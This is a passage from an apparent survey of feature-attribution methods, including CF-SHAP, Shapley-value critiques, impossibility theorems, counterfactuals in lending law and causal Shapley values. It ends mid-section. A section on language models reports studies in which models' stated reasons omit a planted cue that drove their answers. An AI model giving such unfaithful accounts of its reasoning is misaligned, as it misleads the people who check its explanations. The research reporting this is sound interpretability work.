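In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) keep the Shapley formula instead of counting changes, and use counterfactuals to fill in missing features. Their method, CF-SHAP, compares a refused applicant with similar applicants whom the model would approve, not with everyone in the data. They argue that this comparison matters more to people who want to reverse a decision. For each feature, the method also reports whether the counterfactuals have a higher or lower value on average, because a Shapley value alone does not show which way to change the feature.

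Applicant 1 of the earlier lender earned £30,000 and wanted to borrow £20,000, repaying £400 a month. The lender approved applicant 6, who had the same income but wanted a smaller loan with a smaller repayment. Compared with applicant 6, applicant 1's income contributes 0, the loan amount −10 and the repayment −10. The lender also approved applicant 3, who wanted the same loan as applicant 1 but earned £50,000. Compared with applicant 3, applicant 1's income contributes −20 and the other two features contribute 0. If we use applicants 3 and 6 together as the background, the contributions average −10 for income, −5 for the loan amount and −5 for the repayment.

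These are the same scores we got from comparing applicant 1 with the average applicant. Either a higher income or a smaller debt would be enough for approval, but the averages make it look as if all three features should change. CF-SHAP loses the distinction between separate options whenever its counterfactuals change different features.

Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on tree models for three public datasets, using the 100 nearest cases with the other decision as counterfactuals. They changed the top-ranked features in the suggested direction and measured how large a change it took to reverse the decision. CF-SHAP did better than the other attributions they tried. This supports using it to look for changes that would reverse a decision, although the test measures what the method was designed to do.

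### When counts and Shapley values agree

Counting changes and computing Shapley values can also give identical results if both methods are modified. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this. CF-SHAP has to explain the decision instead of the score, and the count has to give each counterfactual one point, divided equally among the features it changes.

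The results then agree if every counterfactual is "maximally sparse", meaning that restoring any of its changed features, alone or with others, brings back the original decision. Every change is then necessary, so the changed features all get the same Shapley value.

Here are the scores for the approved applicant from the start of the section. The first three rows use the counterfactuals (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which correspond to the two minimal flipping sets. The last two rows use (0, 0, 0), which is also a counterfactual but changes more features than necessary.

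| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count, minimal flipping sets | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Divided count, minimal flipping sets | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of the decision, same counterfactuals | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Divided count, (0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value of the decision, (0, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Without sparsity, a count can credit a feature that the model ignores. If a search changes such a feature to make a counterfactual more realistic, the feature gets the same share as the other changed features, although its Shapley value is zero.

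Albini and colleagues extend the proof to other rules from game theory, such as the Banzhaf value, as long as the rule gives equal shares to features that are all indispensable. They also describe a weaker condition than maximal sparsity, but acknowledge that for a single counterfactual it amounts to requiring equal Shapley values. They present using the decision in place of the score as new, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues had already done this, and trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Moeyersoms and colleagues.

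In experiments on three datasets, dividing the points gave almost the same rankings as counting (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). Making the counterfactuals sparse changed the rankings much more (correlations of 0.03 to 0.77). Ordinary counterfactuals therefore often fail to meet the theorem's condition. Enforcing that condition on the LendingClub data made the counterfactuals suggested by the scores less plausible.

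Even when the methods agree, their scores do not show which combinations of changes would reverse the decision. Suppose the lender approved applicants whenever 2·x₁ + x₂ + x₃ was at least 2. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the minimal flipping sets would be {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, so no single change would reverse the decision. Yet the divided count would still be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the Shapley values of the decision relative to (0, 0, 0) would still be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The applicant could not tell from either set of scores whether losing x₁ alone would reverse the decision.

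### Dividing up a single counterfactual

Other methods avoid mixing different counterfactuals by explaining only one at a time. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) starts from a counterfactual that another program has found. Its method, CounterShapley, uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in score among the features that changed. If K features changed, it needs at most 2^K runs of the model, usually far fewer than it would need to divide the change among all features.

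In their example, a model would approve a credit card application if the applicant were 28 instead of 20 and earned $4,000 instead of $1,200. These changes would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.95, and CounterShapley attributes 53.3% of the increase to salary and 46.7% to age. But these percentages apply only to the score. Neither change is more important for the decision, because the applicant needs both to pass the threshold of 0.5.

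Meulemeester and colleagues contrast their method, CounterShapley, with SHAP, which usually compares a case with the average. But CounterShapley values are mathematically the ordinary Shapley values with the counterfactual as the baseline and the signs reversed. For {x₂, x₃} in the lender's example, CounterShapley would attribute a drop of 1 in the score to each change and would leave out the alternative of changing x₁.

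*Aumann-SHAP*, by Belahcen and Mussard (2026), also divides a given counterfactual's effect among the features, but it does not always split interactions equally. It breaks each feature's change into many small steps and computes Shapley values for the steps. For smooth models, the scores approach those of integrated gradients as the steps get smaller. In that limit, for x₁·x₂² + x₃ with every feature going from 0 to 1, x₁ gets 1/3 of its interaction with x₂ and x₂ gets 2/3, instead of half each.

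Belahcen and Mussard call the split of 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth and the equal split biased. But that split depends on assuming that all features change together along a straight line. Someone who first opens a savings account and later finds a guarantor does not follow that line, and many yes-or-no features have no values in between.

The choice also made little difference in most cases. On German credit data, the feature order differed from that of ordinary Shapley values for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%). In a heart disease example, cholesterol's share of an interaction changed from positive to negative, which the researchers describe as a serious medical risk, but the whole interaction was only about 0.01 in the model's output. The calculation also takes a lot of computation when more than about six features change, so the researchers then approximate it. For a score without interactions,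 such as the lender's, the calculation gives the same result as CounterShapley.

### Reasons for a refusal

US lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, which Albini and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper as the key factors that contributed to it. This sounds closer to an attribution than to a counterfactual. The 2023 paper mentions an argument that counterfactuals do not meet the requirement, because a way to change an outcome is not the same as the principal reasons for it.

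Suppose the three-feature lender refuses an applicant with no steady job, savings or guarantor. Compared with someone who has all three, the applicant loses 4 points for the missing job and 1 for each of the others, so the lender would name the missing job as the main reason in a letter. If the applicant found a steady job, the score would be 4 and the lender would refuse again. A counterfactual explanation could be that the lender would have approved the applicant with both a steady job and savings. This is better advice, but it leaves out that a guarantor would have worked in place of savings.

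The reason for a refusal can also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a refused applicant wanted $28,000, about $16,000 more than the average borrower. Reducing the amount to the average would have reversed the decision, so the loan amount was an explanation by itself. The researchers then replaced the averages with values predicted from the applicant's other features, based on people the system would approve. The loan was now only $123 larger than predicted, but income was $32,568 lower, and low income became the only explanation.

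The researchers interpret this as evidence that similar applicants ask for similar amounts. A simpler explanation is that all the loans had the same interest rate and length, so the monthly instalment was enough to predict the amount almost exactly. The method made a large loan look normal because the instalment already indicated its size. A lender could use the same method to remove the loan amount from the reasons for a refusal without changing the model.

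European law leaves more room for counterfactuals. In the Austrian case, over a €10-a-month phone contract, the CJEU said people must be able to understand which of their personal data the automated decision used and how. The German blog datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as requiring an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach a result such as a credit profile. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise or intelligible explanation. The court suggested counterfactual information as one way to meet these requirements, but did not require it in every case.

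A Shapley value could help show how a lender used a piece of data, and a counterfactual could show what difference other data would have made, so the lender may well need both. A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

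## Predicting the model's response to a change from an attribution

People often use an attribution to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. This prediction can be wrong even when the model has only one feature. For example, f(x) = (x − 4)² is 1 at an input of 3 and 16 at a baseline of 0, so every method that satisfies efficiency gives x an attribution of −15. Raising x to 4 lowers the output to 0, and reducing it to 2 raises the output to 4. At an input of 5, the output and attribution are the same as at 3, but raising x by one raises the output to 4, and reducing it by one lowers the output to 0.

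The attribution is the same in both cases because it depends only on the outputs at the input and the baseline. Between 0 and 5, the output first falls by 16 and then rises by 1. The larger fall makes the attribution negative, even though the output is rising near 5. The gradient does distinguish the two cases, since it is −2 at 3 and 2 at 5.

The attribution's sign also depends on which side of the baseline the input lies. Applicant 1's income, for example, had an attribution of −10 because it was below average. In a linear model, dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline corrects for this. For applicant 1, −10 ÷ −10 gives the correct slope of 1 point per £1,000. For (x − 4)² at 5, the same division gives −15 ÷ 5 = −3, which is the average slope between the baseline and the input, but the slope at the input is positive.

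### What the theorem says

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this problem. Someone who knows the input, the baseline and the attributions wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the model's output responds when one feature moves within a certain range around its current value. For example, the output might rise with the feature under the first hypothesis and fall under the second.

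The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. One is efficiency. The other is a form of linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature is continuous, and at least some of the baseline cases have values outside the range in question. If the baseline is a single case, it must lie outside the range.
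- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that follow either hypothesis inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

A test is any rule that uses the attributions to choose a hypothesis, perhaps with some randomness. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis, for whichever model makes this probability lowest. Its sensitivity is the corresponding lowest probability of correctly choosing the second. The theorem states that

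specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1 without any knowledge of the model, so no test based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both efficiency and linearity. The impossibility in the paper's title concerns what people can infer from the results, not whether a method can have both properties.

### Two models with the same attribution

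The proof constructs two models that respond in opposite ways but receive the same attribution. Here are two such models for an input of 3, a baseline of 0 and a range from 2 to 4. Both consist of straight lines between the values shown.

| Value of x | 0 (baseline) | 2 | 3 (input) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The attribution is 1 − 16 = −15 for both models, but raising x to 4 lowers model A's output and raises model B's. Suppose a test outputs "rising" with probability r given an attribution of −15. It is then correct for model A with probability 1 − r and for model B with probability r. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, so they sum to at most 1.

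We can also give either model a different attribution without changing its response between 2 and 4. If model A's output at the baseline were 0 instead of 16, the attribution would be 1. Changing the line's slope outside that range changes the average output over the baseline cases and can produce any attribution. The constructed models ignore all other features, and linearity ensures those features do not affect the result. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the proof to changes in several features at once.

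They leave the conditional version of SHAP to future work, though they expect a similar result. The theorem as stated also excludes yes-or-no features, such as whether a trial applies an eligibility criterion. It therefore doesn't cover one of their own examples, a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's result. That inference is still unsafe, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did for x₁ in the earlier model x₁ − 2·x₁·x₂.

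### Worst cases and averages

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures here, so a single difficult model can make both low. A rule could be right about almost every network that anyone trains and still have no guarantee, so the theorem does not show that people who rely on SHAP are wrong half the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. They consider models of the form a·xⁿ − x at the input x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and baseline values with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4·a − 1 and the slope is 2·a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. They state that this share is always between 25% and 50% when the mean of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1. But their proof also assumes that the baseline mean of x is 0, a condition missing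 from the statement. If 60% of the baseline values are 1 and the rest are 0, the signs differ only 15% of the time for n = 2.

These simple models show that errors can be common. To measure how common they are in practice, the researchers trained neural networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, about wines, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone. Three were image collections, of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of a case, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on each copy.

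They set two tasks:

- In the recourse task, the question was whether raising the feature would lead to a higher output than lowering it. The test answered yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold.
- In the spurious-feature task, the question was whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. This matters if, say, a model that reads X-rays should ignore a watermark. The test answered yes if the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, exceeded a threshold.

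The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each test and compared the rates of correct and false alarms.

| Method | Tabular datasets | Image datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | close to guessing in almost all experiments | close to guessing |
| Integrated gradients | often close to guessing, usually better with the lowest feature values as the baseline | close to guessing |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME | much better than guessing in some experiments, no better in others | close to guessing |

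The recourse test used SHAP crudely. It took a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, which fails even for the lender's formula whenever an applicant's income is below average. Integrated gradients has the same problem when the baseline is an average case. When the baseline consists of the lowest values, no feature is below it, so a positive attribution means that the average slope is positive. This probably explains why that baseline worked better. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline might have worked better than the test's method, although the theorem rules out a guarantee for that approach too.

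Both tasks also concern small changes, which favours gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME because they describe the model near the input. The experiments are good evidence against reading the sign of a SHAP value as the direction in which to change a feature, but weaker evidence that SHAP values contain no usable information about the model's response.

### When an explanation does limit what the model can do

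An explanation can support firm predictions if we know enough about the model in advance. Linear models are the simplest case. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, while efficient and linear methods can still fail. However, how small the change must be depends on the model, and if models can bend arbitrarily sharply, no fixed distance is small enough for all of them.

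In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues examine this condition more closely. They start with a class of models that represents what the recipient already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree with at most five levels. The prediction for a case rules out some models in the class, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it also narrows down the outputs the remaining models could give for a random sample of other cases.

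Suppose we know that the slope of a model changes by at most 2 per unit of x, as it does for (x − 4)². A gradient of −2 at x = 3 then guarantees that the output will not rise as x goes from 3 to 4. Without this limit, the slope could turn positive immediately after 3, and the gradient at 3 would guarantee nothing about the output at any other point.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
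|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slopes | functions with a limit on their slopes and on how fast the slopes change |
| SHAP (marginal) | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | all of the classes above |

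A tree with K levels has at most 2^K different outputs, so knowing some of them narrows down the rest. A tree of unlimited depth, however, can give each case in any finite sample its own tiny region, so its outputs for other cases can change without affecting the SHAP values of the cases being explained. This holds even for sums of single-feature trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. For example, SHAP can give the correct contribution for an income of £30,000 while the contribution at £30,001 could be anything.

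Correlated features can also make SHAP uninformative for a class of models where it would otherwise help. If two features are always equal, changing the model's outputs for off-manifold inputs changes the marginal SHAP values without affecting any real prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features are always equal, the explanation gives no information about real cases for models that are constant within each square of a grid and average zero.

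The nearest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to the original must receive the original decision. Integer programs for linear models prove that the counterfactual they find is the nearest. Many other search programs do not, so a closer input could also change the decision.

An explanation counts as uninformative if it can't rule out any pattern of outputs with certainty, even if it makes some patterns much less likely. An explanation that narrows the possible outputs only in a tiny region around the input still counts as informative, though it may be useless to the person who asked for it. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient. They show that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, and suggest that developers supply information about the model's complexity with each explanation.

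### Scores for features that cannot change the output

A different criticism uses models so small that we can list every output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal flipping set.

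One of their models has three yes-or-no features. It outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and x₁ and x₂ alone determine it, so x₃ is irrelevant. If all eight possible inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. x₃ gets a nonzero score because knowing its value changes the expected output when x₁ is unknown.

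Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a smaller example in which even the ranking is reversed.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), changing x₂ alone leaves the output at 1, while changing x₁ alone raises it to 3/2. The average output is 3/4 with no features known, 1 if we know x₁, 5/4 if we know x₂, and 1 if we know both. Feature x₁ therefore adds 1/4 when it comes first and −1/4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature x₂ adds 1/2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

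*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a more extreme example, a decision tree with four features in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of variables. The first paper assumes that all combinations of values are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data, so these examples do not show how often the problem occurs with ordinary models and data.

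Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores correctly measure something other than the model's response to a change. In the table above, x₂ has a large effect when x₁ is 0, and the Shapley value includes that possibility. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but someone who used the scores to decide which feature to change would still choose x₂, and the output would stay the same.

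The critics now propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the value function. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. The scores in the last example then become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Among other proposed repairs, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) offers measures that also derive from the Shapley value, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) mentions work that uses voting-power indices.

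A score based on guarantees is zero for irrelevant features, but it does not show the direction or size of the model's response. For example, x₁ would still score 1 if changing it lowered the output to −100. For models with continuous outputs, someone also has to choose how large a difference counts as a change. Checking whether a set of features guarantees an output can also require far more computation than averaging over a sample.

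### Changing the input and running the model

The most direct way to learn how a model responds to a change in its input is to make the change and run the model. For the model (x − 4)² at x = 3, two extra runs give the outputs at x = 2 and x = 4. This requires no baseline or value function, and if the model has no randomness, the result is exact for the inputs tried.

To draw conclusions about inputs between those tested, we need a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit change in the feature, and we want to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range. Testing eleven random values in that range would then find a difference with probability at least 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%, and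 the test never reports a difference if the output never changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind and show that the number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Limiting how fast the output can change does not give SHAP or integrated gradients similar guarantees, because the proof of the impossibility theorem still holds under such a limit.

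Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 12 features and five possible values for each, there are 48 ways to change one feature, 1,056 ways to change two, and about 244 million combinations in total. An attribution can help choose which changes to try first. A wrong guess then wastes a few runs of the model but does not lead to a wrong conclusion.

Direct tests can also use inputs that never occur, such as a smaller loan for applicant 1 with the same repayment. When features are correlated, realistic joint changes are therefore worth testing as well as single ones.

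### Testing explanations of language models

Direct tests are harder with language models because their answers vary between runs and a prompt can be edited in countless ways. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate such tests with a system called CHIVE. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and a second language model looks for surprising behaviour, proposes causes and edits the prompt to check them.

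One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds its second number to a random number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the system renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names were a cause of the mistake.

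The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved it by at most 15, and left out everything in between. They also filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that disappeared when another program made the same edit in different words.

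A claim can be labeled false even when the edit had an effect. With 30 answers per prompt and rates near 50%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points, so an edit with a true effect of 30 points would sometimes have a measured effect below the cutoff of 15. Because the cutoffs are far apart, chance alone is unlikely to change a claim's label from false to true.

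Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether interpretability tools help predict these results. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, Claude could also use one of three tools that read the tested model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them into labelled components.

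Gemma's results on 1,294 claims appear below, along with those of two other predictors. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
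| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly named the cause in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit had changed the behaviour.

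In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma chose the channel "xqc", which was the default value for a different tool in the same prompt. Replacing that default eliminated the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which had suggested that Gemma picked a well-known name.

The study did not test SHAP or other input attributions, so it does not show that those would fail too. The researchers also did not let the predictors run the edits, because that would have revealed the answers. They acknowledge that their test is a stand-in for harder questions for which no clean edit exists, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested.

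### Asking the model for its reasons

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) compared such explanations with a known cause by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations from three of the four models in the study cited the expert's choice as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and those from the fourth did so in 6.4%.

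Leaving out the sentence does not prove that it had no effect on the explanation, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue inside the models. In the strongest case among the first three models, he found a direction in the activations that closely matched the cue, and altering it changed the model's tendency to name one option or another in its explanation. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Finding information inside a model, or showing that a component affects its output, is therefore not enough to show that the model uses that information. The fourth model passed one of the tests, but the result is hard to interpret because the edits being compared differed in size.

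Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 on the measure above. However, when two models each learned from data about themselves and about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning patterns in behaviour, and there was no sign that the models had special access to their own workings. Training on free-form explanations worked less well. Specific but wrong claims often misled strong models that relied on the trained models' explanations to predict behaviour.

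### Words that depend on one another

The words in a prompt depend on one another, much as correlated features do. An attribution method that deletes or masks one word at a time often leaves a sentence that nobody would write. An edit can instead replace a word with another that fits, so the model still receives a natural prompt.

In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Gemma wrote a short introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" and invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. When the researchers replaced "Crew" with "Fans", the charity story disappeared, even though "Gave" was still there. The model apparently interpreted "Gave" differently with a different recipient. The edit shows that "Crew" mattered in this headline, but it doesn't show that the word generally leads to stories about charity.

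Edits can also change several words together. Suppose that two phrases in a prompt both suggest the same answer, and that tests give these rates for the behaviour:

| Prompt | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| First phrase replaced | 78% |
| Second phrase replaced | 77% |
| Both phrases replaced | 5% |

Replacing one phrase at a time would suggest that neither phrase matters, although the two together account for almost all of the behaviour. In the randomNum example, the system renamed max and min together, so this result alone does not show whether both names were necessary. Testing each name separately would take two more edited prompts.

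An edit compares two particular wordings, and the replacement brings its own associations. "Fans" are more numerous than "Crew", and they are not the actor's colleagues. Trying several replacements helps to separate the possible causes. If "Audience" and "Viewers" also removed the charity story but "Cameramen" did not, the size of the group or its connection to the actor would be a more likely cause than the word "Crew" itself. Distinguishing between those two would require another edit, such as one that names a small group of strangers.

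## From the model's inputs to causes in the world

Running a model on changed inputs shows how the model responds, but people act on the world, not on a model's input. Three kinds of change are easy to confuse:

- Someone edits one input and leaves the others as they are.
- Someone changes a variable in the world, and other features change as a result.
- Someone changes the real outcome that the model predicts, such as whether a borrower repays.

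Two small models show how far apart these can be. Their features are in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is average.

In the earnings model, x₁ is a person's training, x₂ is their earnings, and the score is 2·x₂. In the world, training raises earnings:

X₂ = 0.8·X₁ + noise

The marginal attribution of training is 0 for everyone because the model doesn't use it. But if a person's training rises by 1, their earnings rise by 0.8 and their score rises by 1.6.

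In the balance model, x₁ is the amount in a person's bank account on the day they apply, and the score is 2·x₁. The balance is only a symptom of the person's financial security, C, which the lender cannot observe and which determines how much they repay:

X₁ = 0.8·C + noise

Y = 2.5·C + noise

If all of these are jointly normal, people with a balance of x₁ have an average outcome of 2.5 × 0.8·x₁ = 2·x₁. No model could predict better on average from the balance alone. But an applicant who raises the balance by 1 by borrowing from a friend for a day raises their score by 2 points without becoming more likely to repay.

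The table compares the two models, assuming that the outcome in the earnings example is 2·X₂ plus noise.

| Effect of raising x₁ by 1 | Earnings model | Balance model |
|---|---|---|
| On the score, if only the input changes | 0 | 2 |
| On the score, if x₁ changes in the world | 1.6 | 2 |
| On the real outcome, if x₁ changes in the world | 1.6 | 0 |

### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the earnings example, arrows run from training to earnings and from earnings to the outcome, so earnings are a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. In the balance example, financial security is a confounder, a common cause that makes the balance and the outcome rise and fall together even though neither affects the other.

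*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard example about a farmer's sprinkler to explain the difference between observing and acting. The season affects the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, and the rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement slippery. If we see that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes, we learn something about the season and therefore about the rain. If the farmer turns it on for ten minutes regardless of the season, we learn nothing about either. In the causal graph, the farmer's action removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and leaves the other arrows in place. Researchers write do(X = x) for an action that sets X to x.

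We often cannot tell from data which graph is right. Training and earnings could have the same correlation of 0.8 if high earners bought more training, if having wealthy parents increased both, or if each increased the other. Kaddour and colleagues note that causal assumptions often cannot be tested with the available data. The methods below therefore all need some knowledge from outside the data, though some need more than others.

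### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but use a value function based on actions:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Someone sets the features in S to their values, and the missing features respond only if they depend on those features in the graph. For a person whose training and earnings are both 1, the earnings model gives a score of 2. Setting training alone gives an expected score of 1.6, and setting earnings alone gives 2. Training therefore contributes 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its causal Shapley value is the average, 0.8, and earnings get 1.2.

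A year earlier, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had instead used causal knowledge to choose which feature orders to average over. They kept the conditional value function but included only orders in which known causes come before their effects. Training then always comes first, so it gets 1.6 and earnings get 0.4. These values satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except symmetry.

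Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on four graphs that fit the same data. The scores for training and earnings in our example are as follows.

| What happens in the world | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training affects earnings | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Earnings affect training | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
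| A hidden cause affects both | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 and 2 |
| Each affects the other | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 |

The marginal and conditional scores do not use the graph, so they stay the same when it changes. The asymmetric method credits training even when a hidden cause produces the whole correlation and more training would not change the score. Heskes and colleagues also prove that causal Shapley values equal marginal Shapley values if hidden common causes explain all the dependence between features, and equal conditional Shapley values if mutual influence explains it all. Anyone who reads a marginal or conditional score as a statement about the world therefore makes a causal assumption, perhaps without noticing.

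Asymmetric and causal values both require a partial order of the features, for example that age comes before education, but not a complete graph. For causal values, the user must also state whether features at the same stage share a hidden cause or affect one another. The shapr package now computes both kinds of values and, according to *shapr* (2025), requires this same information.

Heskes and colleagues tried the methods on a model of daily bicycle rentals. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal explanations were nearly the same for both days and mostly credited the temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for the October date and warm for the December one. The asymmetric explanations mostly credited the season, and the causal ones divided the credit between season and temperature. The researchers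 find the causal explanations the most natural, but they did not test this on users.

Frye and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric score is useful to an auditor, but it is still based on associations, so it includes any non-causal link between sex and the later features.

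Asymmetric values also have a technical weakness, which is that they can change when someone adds a causal arrow of zero strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. At (0, 0) the output is 0, which is 1/2 below the average, and each feature gets −1/4. Adding a zero-strength arrow from x₁ to x₂ changes the asymmetric values to 0 and −1/2, although the model and data are the same. Causal Shapley values stay at −1/4 each.

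The main problem with causal Shapley values is that they are not causal effects. Raising training from 0 to 1 raises the expected score by 1.6, but training gets only 0.8, because in half of the orders we set earnings before training. As with conditional scores, training's share also shrinks if we add a copy of it, even though its effect stays the same. One such copy is a certificate that records the training exactly and passes its whole effect on to earnings.

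Janzing and colleagues based their case for marginal values on the separation between a program's inputs and the real features. Heskes and colleagues also deliberately reject this separation. Both positions are consistent, since the first explains what the program does with its inputs and the second also explains how those inputs came about.

### Scoring the arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid dividing credit between a cause and its mediator by scoring the arrows of the graph instead of the features. Compare the person with training and earnings of 1 to an average person. Training accounts for 0.8 of the earnings, so the other 0.2 is noise, meaning everything else that affects earnings. The arrows get these scores:

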